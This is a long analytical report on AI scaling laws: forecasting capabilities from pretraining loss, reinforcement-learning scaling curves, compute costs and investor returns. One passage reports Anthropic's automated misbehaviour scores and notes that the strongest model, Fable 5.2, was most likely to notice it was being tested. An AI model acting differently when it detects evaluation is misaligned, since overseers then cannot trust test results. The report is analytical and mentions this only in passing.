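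Most of this research uses tests in which the model picks an answer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied problems that a model has to solve in writing, which is closer to what customers want. They used the Pythia family of models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school maths problems from a set called GSM8K and 128 competition problems. They fitted

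−log(pass rate) = E + A / C^α

where C is the compute and E, A and α are constants. This is OpenAI's GPT-4 formula with a floor added. They then hid the result of the most expensive model and tried to predict it from cheaper ones.

On the school problems, the predictions became reliable only when they drew on some models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error then settled at around 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, that would mean a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but a 100-fold extrapolation is much shorter than the 10,000-fold extrapolation of GPT-4's loss.

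The curve also changed with the number of attempts allowed. When a problem counted as solved if any of k attempts succeeded, the floor E shrank as k grew and was close to zero by 100 attempts. The exponent rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. Extra compute therefore looks more valuable to someone who can make many attempts and check them automatically than to someone who needs the first answer to be right.

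The team also found a promising relation between the pass rate and the probability each model gave to a correct written solution supplied with the problem. The constants of this relation hardly changed even when the team estimated them from models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. However, the predictions were no more accurate overall, and a laboratory that hasn't trained the large model would first have to forecast the probability that model will give to those solutions. The study also covers only one family of fairly old and weak models.

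The score depends on how people use a model as well as on how it was trained. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula with one term for training compute and another for the length of the prompt, which held up to 511 worked examples. They fitted it to versions of two Llama 2 models and tested it on five other models. Most errors were near or below 5 points, including all those for the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. But Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, did 26 points better than predicted on common-sense questions. This was the largest error, and it was on a model with a different training recipe, which fits the evidence that these relations don't carry over well between recipes.

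### Equal loss and unequal ability at Anthropic and OpenAI

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan published figures for whole products in a post on measuring model capabilities. The post was part of a debate between Anthropic and OpenAI about how to pace AI development. He paired each model's pretraining loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The values below come from 机器之心's account of the post. A second Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the same scores for the OpenAI models.

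| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses are comparable only within one company, because each company uses its own test text. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic's models also split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict.

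Between June 2024 and February 2025, scores rose by more than 10 points across the three Claude Sonnet models, with no measurable change in loss. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't reflect. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss.

GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5, which came out before OpenAI had combined its largest pretrained models with the training in long reasoning that produced o1 and o3. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. The lower loss did bring more ability, but over the same period OpenAI found a way to gain twice as much without lowering the loss.

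Anthropic's 2026 models give more support to the link between lower loss and useful abilities. From Fable 5 through Fable 5.2 to an unreleased model from November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 to 0.225, while the score rose from 169.9 to 179.4 to 186.3. But the gain per unit of reduction in loss varied a lot. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.006, three times as much, but the score rose by only 2.0. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4). It may have had less post-training, though the figures alone don't show whether it did.

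Kaplan still defends loss as a forecasting tool and would keep it as an early warning alongside measures of the finished model. He was responding to a proposal by Pachocki, who goes further and sees the techniques added after pretraining as mostly ways to harness intelligence that prediction has already produced. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also values loss because it summarizes broad ability in one number, does not max out as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

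Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit that companies agree not to cross. Besides noting that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, he argues that such a limit would push companies to rely on reinforcement learning even more, and that they could easily evade it. For example, a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. A laboratory has no reason to deceive itself this way when planning its own run, but the example still matters for planning because it shows that a difference in loss between two training recipes may not lead to a difference in the finished product.

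Kaplan also gives some evidence that better pretraining improves more than test scores. Anthropic post-trained four models of increasing strength at about the same time and scored how often they misbehaved in automated tests. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Reliable behaviour is worth money to customers, so this would be a benefit that benchmarks miss. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice that it was being tested.

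### What a planner may infer from a predicted loss

A forecast of lower loss is good evidence that a model will be better on average over many tasks, provided the training data and post-training stay much the same. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends in the combined results of dozens of tests than in the results of single tests. This supports what Ganguli and colleagues argue, that a business with many different uses for a model can rely on its average performance. A company that wants a large model for one purpose, such as checking contracts, has much less reason to rely on the loss.

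The size of the average gain is harder to predict than its direction. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the capability score rose by about 3.6 points for each 0.01-nat drop in loss. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761 and a score of 176.4, it rose by about 1.9 points for the same drop, even though OpenAI was also improving its post-training. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss 0.029 nats lower than Astra's. At these two rates, its score would be about 6 to 10 points higher, but a change in post-training could easily raise or lower the score by as much again.

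Planners can infer very little from a predicted loss about which new abilities a model will have. Pachocki, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, expects "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Mowshowitz quotes a sharper response to OpenAI's loss record from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who wrote that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the record's vertical axis. Pachocki has seen more of the relevant data than almost anyone, so a planner outside OpenAI is unlikely to predict new abilities better from a loss curve.

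For a task the laboratory has in mind, a trial run is more informative than the curve. The results on written maths problems suggest training a model with about 1% of the large run's compute on the data the laboratory means to use. If the model's scores on the task are well above guessing and have risen steadily from smaller models, a forecast for the large run may be accurate to within a few points. If the scores are still no better than guessing, the laboratory has no basis for a forecast on that task, even if it can predict the loss well.

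## Curves for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. One showed accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute o1 used to reason about the problems. In both plots, accuracy rose along a fairly straight line with compute on a logarithmic axis.

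Developers have since spent heavily on both. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. But OpenAI had warned that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining, so the argument from loss curves doesn't automatically apply.

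### Success rates instead of loss

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers plot the success rate on a set of problems, usually as pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. This curve tracks usefulness more closely because it measures success at actual tasks. But a curve for maths problems is weak evidence of how well the model handles contracts, and a success rate can't go above 100%.

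A straight line against the logarithm of compute must therefore fail eventually. Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve instead:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The next table uses invented values, with a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 65%, a midpoint of 10 units and B equal to 1. The right-hand column gives values from a straight line with the same slope as the S-curve at its midpoint.

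| Compute | S-curve | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.4% | 29.0% |
| 10 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 30 | 53.8% | 54.9% |
| 100 | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| 1,000 | 64.6% | 94.3% |
| 10,000 | 65.0% | 120.2% |

A laboratory that stopped at 30 units could hardly tell the two curves apart, but for the next hundredfold increase, one predicts a gain of about 11 points and the other predicts an impossible score.

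Well past the midpoint, the S-curve turns into a power law with a limit, like the loss curves with a floor:

R ≈ A − (A − R₀) × (C_mid / C)^B

Khatri and colleagues also fitted this kind of power law to their longest run. With data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour), it predicted a ceiling of 100%. When the data started at 5,000 GPU-hours, it predicted 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run did level off near 65%. The power law doesn't model the slow start of training, so early points distort it, and a reinforcement learning run provides too few measurements to discard many (this fit had about 75). The comparison slightly favoured the S-curve because the team considered only ceilings between 45% and 80% when fitting it, but its estimate was well inside that range.

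### What 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments showed

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 maths problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Another curve, fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, remained accurate up to 45,000. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the estimated ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points either way.

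These forecasts are accurate, but they extrapolate only two- or threefold, compared with at least 10,000-fold for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. They also predict only the rest of a run that has already started, so they can help a laboratory decide whether to finish a run but not whether to start one.

The curves were more useful for comparing training recipes. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the predicted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Small batches did better at first but had a lower ceiling than large ones. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A laboratory that keeps whichever recipe performs best in a short run may therefore pick the wrong one, as AT&T's researchers could have done with their digit readers in 1993.

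Instability during a run is a bigger worry in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. The team's first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the model's answers exceeded the length limit. A curve fitted to the stable part of a run can't predict such a breakdown. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME, an outside test, rose too in the longest run, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stalled while the held-out score kept improving.

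### Fits from 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported log-linear gains, meaning that each tenfold increase in training steps added about the same number of points. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. The horizontal axis showed steps, though, and each step takes more compute if the model's answers grow longer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) described log-linear improvement over many thousands of steps. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, so its score on that exam can rise by at most three more points. A developer can switch to a harder test but would need to plot a new curve for it.

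Both companies plotted runs they had already completed, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested forecasts in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus some coding. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

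The two shapes were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and scored lower than the line predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests and for averages over many tests, but unreliable for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically that both formulas can approximate the same learning process over a limited range of compute, so a planner can't tell from a good fit which one to extend.

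Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, came closer to the planner's problem by varying both stages. They pretrained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two. Their fitted law was

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the success rate when C_RL equals C_ref, and g gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in C_RL.

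Models with lower pretraining loss had higher success rates after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Pretraining on more tokens raised the starting point for reinforcement learning and also made the gains from it steeper. The team saw the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text. Khatri and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Scout beat the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

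This relation supports using a loss curve to justify pretraining, but it holds for a fixed recipe and a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. The Claude and GPT models that had equal loss but different ability differed in both.

The gains also depend on how customers use the model. A customer who needs the first answer to be right will usually benefit more than one who can check a thousand answers automatically. In the chess study, reinforcement learning clearly raised the chance that a single attempt succeeds (pass@1) but did little for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does (pass@16). Cheng and colleagues often found that a model solved fewer maths problems in 1,024 attempts after reinforcement learning than before, although it did better on the first attempt. But on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to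 51%, and Meta reported gains in pass@16 on its training problems.

### What a straight line costs

If accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Toby Ord worked out these factors from OpenAI's charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Using 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. The chart for o3 fits this estimate, since its score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At these rates, each additional 10 points takes 2.2 times the reasoning compute or 4.6 times the reinforcement learning compute.

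A laboratory pays for reinforcement learning once, but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt at each problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%. Using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%, a gain of 10 points for about 16 times as many attempts. Comparing two Claude models, Ord attributes most of the improvement from reasoning training to chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, which make each use more expensive.

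However, the two costs can offset each other. Ord estimates that o3, after about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed only a third as many tokens to reach the same score. This is worthwhile for a company with many users, much like over-training a small model to make it cheaper to run. Developers can also train directly for shorter reasoning, as Meta did by penalizing Muse Spark for long thinking. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again to reach higher scores.

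Ord's multiples are rough because he read the slopes off company charts, and the training curves he had covered only AIME. Better training methods can also shift the trend line. But developers themselves report log-linear gains, so his central point about cost is hard to dispute.

### Patel's question and Amodei's answer

In the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that pretraining had public trends across many orders of magnitude, while for reinforcement learning "there's no publicly known scaling law". He asked Amodei what the scaling hypothesis now was.

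Amodei replied that his view had not changed since 2017. He thinks clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, chiefly compute, plenty of broad data, long training and an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning rewards on tasks. He said Anthropic saw log-linear gains on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks, "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training".

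Patel's claim was a little too strong, because Khatri and colleagues had published their fits the previous October. Still, those fits covered a far narrower range of compute than the pretraining trends Patel had in mind. Amodei may well have seen better curves, but he gave no figures, so listeners could not check them.

Amodei also expected reinforcement learning to generalize as it spread from maths contests to code and many other tasks, just as language models had generalized once they were trained on a broad sample of the web. Cheng and colleagues found mixed results. Training on maths always improved maths scores, but the same training data moved the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tests. But their training data was narrow, and Amodei would expect such data to generalize poorly. Few public studies have tested the broad training he described.

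### Where the next unit of compute brought more

Even if pretraining and reinforcement learning both follow smooth curves, the same proportional increase can produce a much larger gain in one than in the other. Ord's "educated guess" is that matching the gain from 100 times as much pretraining would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. By that estimate, a tenfold increase in pretraining gives three times the gain of a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

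But reinforcement learning at first brought large gains for little extra compute, because developers had done so little of it. If the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 took total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute for pretraining, as Ord supposes for illustration, it would have raised the total by only about 9%. His exchange rate also implies a relative return, though he does not calculate it. If P is the compute used for pretraining and R the compute used for reinforcement learning, an extra unit of compute brings roughly P/(3R) times as much gain in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

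| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Return on the next unit, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| 1% | 33 times |
| 10% | 3.3 times |
| 33% | equal |
| 100% | one third |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues cite, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so by this formula the next unit of reinforcement learning compute was worth about nine units of pretraining compute. According to Ord, an xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that ratio, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

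The returns are equal when reinforcement learning takes a quarter of total training compute. Shen and colleagues' fitted law gives a similar result for chess, where the best share rises from about 20% to 28% as the budget grows. The agreement may be partly luck, since one figure comes from a guess about frontier models and the other from small chess models. But both suggest that moving money into reinforcement learning made sense in early 2025 and that the advantage could not last.

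Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* made a similar prediction. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the shift to reasoning models, but o1 came out five months after the estimated change, so the timing is only weak evidence that reasoning models caused it.

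In November 2025 Ord thought that reinforcement learning could be scaled up tenfold perhaps once or twice more before it became too expensive, and he said that pretraining progress had stalled. OpenAI's loss record supports his claim about pretraining until early 2026, when the loss fell sharply. That fall could mean that OpenAI was catching up, or that developers had used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning and gone back to pretraining. Meta also rebuilt its pretraining. It fitted a scaling law to small models and concluded that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick to reach the same capabilities.

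A laboratory that divides its budget between the two stages now needs a curve that covers both. Shen and colleagues tested their curve on models with at most a billion parameters, and even within that range the best split between the stages changed with the budget.

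## From a better model to a return on the money

A laboratory can forecast a model's loss correctly, find the model as useful as it hoped, and still lose money on it. Return, the last of the five steps, depends on demand, prices, running costs, competitors and when the revenue arrives. The scaling curve includes none of these.

### Prices, running costs and the length of a lead

Sam Altman estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year. In *Three Observations*, he cites a steeper drop, by a factor of about 150, in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Lower prices bring in more revenue only if usage grows enough. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) announces an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, so customers now have to buy five times as many Luna tokens to bring in the same revenue.

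Running costs also fall, though not always at the same rate as prices. In the same post, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, writes that recent software improvements cut the cost of serving the company's models by 20%. Larger models cost more to run, but in his 2023 conversation with Midha, Dario Amodei expected the increase to stay manageable. If a laboratory follows the Chinchilla rule, model size grows only as the square root of training compute, so a run with 100 times the compute produces a model about ten times as expensive to run, before any gain from faster chips.

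A lead over competitors is usually short. Looking back on 2025, Epoch AI judged that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available within a year, which makes it hard to keep a market advantage without continual improvement. A lead that short can still be worth paying for. Aaron Levie, whose software company Box buys models from Anthropic, told Big Technology that being six months or a year ahead is clearly an advantage, especially in coding.

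The loss curves give a reason to expect shorter leads. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually leave even the biggest spenders with little advantage. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a company with ten times its rival's compute gets a loss 0.059 nats lower if the rival has GPT-3's budget, but only 0.022 nats lower if the rival has about 290 times that budget. The argument covers raw compute and a fixed kind of text, so a company might still protect its lead with better data or reinforcement learning. The argument also matters less if customers will pay a lot for a small difference.

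### One correct forecast, two financial results

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that reaches exactly the loss it predicted. The other assumptions, all invented, are these:

- (Training) The run costs $1 billion.
- (Capacity) The laboratory reserves computers for two years of serving customers, at $500 million a year. They can handle 100 trillion tokens a year, which works out at $5 per million tokens, and the laboratory pays whether or not it uses them.
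- (Price) Rivals catch up, so the market price falls by 60% a year, from $20 per million tokens to $8 and then $3.20.
- (Demand) Once customers have adopted the model, they buy 100 trillion tokens a year.

Customers adopt the model immediately in the first case but take a year in the second, perhaps because their lawyers and security teams have to approve it.

| Millions of dollars | Customers buy at once | Customers buy a year late |
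|---|---|---|
| Training | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Capacity for two years | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Revenue in year 1 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Revenue in year 2 | 800 | 800 |
| Result | +800 | −1,200 |

The model, its loss and its usefulness are the same in both columns. A third year of sales would not help in the second case, because the price would by then be below the $5 cost of capacity.

Lower prices account for $1.5 billion of the $2 billion difference, and the idle year for the other $500 million. If rivals had also been a year late, the laboratory could have sold at $20 in year 2 and $8 in year 3, and would have made $300 million even after paying for a year of idle computers. A delay in revenue reduces profit most when the model's lead is short.

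### Why a confident company may buy less compute

Amodei used much the same reasoning in early 2026 to explain Anthropic's spending. He had said that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" would probably exist within one to three years, so Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could get.

Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but less sure when the revenue would follow. Even to adopt Claude Code, a programming tool that one developer can set up easily, large companies need legal approval, security permissions and changes to the way people work. He thought the first trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, or conceivably five.

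Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to order them before it knows what its revenue will be when they open. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. With fivefold growth in both years, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill.

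He also sketched how a company could make a steady profit. Suppose it pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half for training. The other half serves customers who bring in $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. If customers bring in only $75 billion, the company loses $25 billion, though it can use the idle computers for research. If revenue is growing tenfold a year but runs a year behind the forecast, the company takes in $15 billion and loses $85 billion. These figures exclude staff and other costs.

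In this discussion, the scaling curve served as an argument against spending more on training. Patel suggested that a company expecting fast progress should put more than half its compute into training. Amodei answered that raising the share from 50% to 70% would cost $20 billion and make the training run only 1.4 times as large. By the 2020 study's exponent, that would lower the loss by about 1.7%. Amodei thought the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel was not fully persuaded, since even a small improvement in a genius-level machine could be worth a great deal.

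Amodei also distinguishes the profit on one model from the company's profit. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it is $7 billion short in the year of those sales. Patel objected that the company can't really keep the $2 billion, because it would lose its margins within months if it stopped training. Amodei expects training budgets to level off eventually, leaving three or four suppliers with distinct products and reasonable margins, as in cloud computing. This is a forecast about competition, for which scaling laws provide no evidence.

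Buying too little compute also has a downside, as Amodei acknowledged. Epoch AI reported later in 2026 that Anthropic had moved to secure more compute, including some rented from SpaceX, as demand for its models grew rapidly. This suggests that Anthropic had been too cautious, although a company that has to rent extra computers at short notice is in much less trouble than one that can't pay for those it ordered.

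### The price of the run and of the experiments before it

An investor also has to pay for more than the training run that the curve describes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of released models with what three companies spent on computing for research and development.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
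|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough estimates because they depend on assumptions about prices and how efficiently the chips ran. The estimates for OpenAI also depend on press reports of its spending.

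Only part of the remaining 90% of OpenAI's spending went on the scaling experiments behind the forecast, and nobody outside the company knows how much. Fitting a curve is fairly cheap once a laboratory has a good training recipe, as the smaller GPT-3 models showed. Finding that recipe probably costs more, and the curve is of little use without it.

In the worked example, the $1 billion run made a profit of $800 million. At OpenAI's ratio, that run would come with another $9.4 billion of research computing, so even the successful case would be a heavy loss unless the research also served other models. The research may also help competitors, because, as Denain and Wu point out, a company behind the frontier can skip many failed experiments by watching what works for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

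Forecasts of the final run's cost have been less accurate than forecasts of its loss. In September 2023 Amodei told Midha that the most expensive models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several companies to train models costing around $1 billion in 2024 and several billion dollars, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025.

Single runs cost much less than Amodei forecast. For GPT-4.5, the best-documented large run of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing cost of current frontier runs at around $500 million and projected $1–10 billion for the next generation. Amodei's forecast was therefore more than double these estimates for 2024 and at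 least several times too high for 2025.

Even late in 2026, many training runs cost less than his figure for 2024. McCandlish gave 10^26 FLOP as the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. That much compute would cost about $225 million on chips like those in Denain and Wu's estimate, running at a quarter of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour. The upper limit on cost may be higher because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

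The forecast looks better if it covers everything needed to develop a model, since OpenAI's research computing alone cost $5 billion in 2024. But Amodei was comparing his figures with the $100 million models of 2023, which suggests the narrower reading. His error was about how companies would spend their money. He expected the scaling laws to continue and companies to spend more on ever larger runs, but much of the money went to experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers instead. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100 times with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5.

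### Whether small reductions in loss can pay

In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gave the best-known argument that the curves are bad news for investors. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the 2020 exponent, each step would lower the loss by about 19%. Ord accepts that each model was perceptibly better than the last, but in most fields people would take a merely perceptible gain from 70 times the resources as a sign that an approach was failing to scale. In his view, better algorithms reduce the compute needed but don't remove the problem, because the next improvement still takes many times more compute than the last.

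Ord also provides much of the counterargument. Loss is a technical measure, and revenue might rise far faster than loss falls. A drop of a few hundredths of a nat could make a model reliable enough to do a job that customers now pay people to do. Ord suggests that financial returns rising faster than spending would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Revenue from each model could fund the next until power, chips or data ran short. If AI could eventually do more than half of all human work, even a cost thousands of times higher might be worth paying.

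Altman makes the strongest form of this reply when he claims that the value of intelligence grows super-exponentially. Ordinary exponential growth would not be enough if each added unit of intelligence took ten times the resources but only doubled the value. Value keeps up with spending only if each unit multiplies the value by at least ten. With super-exponential growth the multiplier keeps rising, so it would eventually pass ten, but *Three Observations* does not estimate what it is now.

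Altman was also writing about value to society, not revenue. In the same essay he compares AI with the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that people rarely think about the companies that make it. If the comparison holds, much of the value may go to customers, and the investors who paid for the training would receive only part of it.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, turned the disagreement into a formula. In their model, each potential customer buys only if quality is above some threshold, such as being good enough to handle that customer's support requests. Quality, q, rises as a power law in the model's size and its training text, and is roughly one divided by the part of the loss above the floor. The company can charge

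price = ω × f(q) − δ × t

where t is the number of tokens it sells, and ω and δ are constants. The function f depends on how customers' thresholds are distributed:

f(q) = (1 − q^−γ) / γ

When γ is −1, f rises in a straight line with quality. As γ approaches zero, f becomes the logarithm of quality, so each equal rise in price takes a fixed multiple of quality. The company then chooses model size N, training tokens D and sales t to maximise

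profit = price × t − (6ND + 2Nt) / E

Here E is the number of operations a dollar buys. The 6ND operations are for training and the 2Nt for serving.

These formulas show how fast demand would have to grow for a larger run to pay. If serving costs are small, profit before training costs is proportional to f(q) squared. With an exponent of 0.35 for model size, close to the corrected Chinchilla value, ten times the training compute raises quality by half. If f rises linearly with quality, profit before training costs grows by a factor of about 2.2, while training costs grow tenfold. For that profit to grow tenfold too, the price customers will pay has to rise almost as the cube of quality. Hao and Merrill regard anything faster than linear growth as an unconventional assumption, though one that someone who expects AI to be exceptionally transformative might make.

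Training budgets can still grow profitably in their model, mainly because computing gets cheaper and methods improve. With logarithmic demand and recent rates of progress, they calculate that the most profitable training budget can grow at most 4.1-fold a year. They conclude that laboratories are expanding too fast, because training compute is growing fivefold a year. However, the fivefold figure is growth in operations, not in spending, which is what their limit applies to. They also assume that a dollar buys 37% more operations each year, so spending needs to grow only about 3.65-fold for compute to grow fivefold, which is within the limit.

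This doesn't show that current budgets are right, because the limit is only an upper bound and the company has a monopoly in the model. Competition would probably lower the return. The result depends mainly on γ, which nobody has measured. The model gives a clearer answer if fresh text runs out, because cheaper hardware then lowers the best training budget. The company can spend less to train the largest model its text can support, and spending the savings on a bigger run wouldn't be profitable.

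### What persuaded investors

Anthropic's founders needed a lot of money before they had a product. Midha recalls them saying around 2020 that they could get by with about "$500". Amodei meant $500 million, though Midha assumed they meant $500,000.

Amodei told Big Technology that he pitched Anthropic as having the people to build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost. By mid-2025 he had raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. A scaling law could support this pitch by showing how much better a laboratory's models could be if each dollar bought ten times as much training. But the evidence that Anthropic could be that efficient was the team's record. Eric Schmidt also invested because of the people. He did not know the revenue, the market or even the product, and expected Anthropic to be an interesting research laboratory.

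Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed Ventures, who led a $3.5 billion investment in early 2025, had more evidence because Anthropic already had customers, but he still started from the size of the market. He reasoned that AI able to do knowledge work could bring in ten times the revenue of the large cloud platforms, for a potential market of $15–20 trillion. From this he concluded that an investor could pay $60 billion or even $100 billion for the whole company and still earn a venture capitalist's return. His calculation assumes that models will become able to do the work, and a loss curve gives some support for that. It also assumes that Anthropic will keep a share of the proceeds, which a loss curve does not support.

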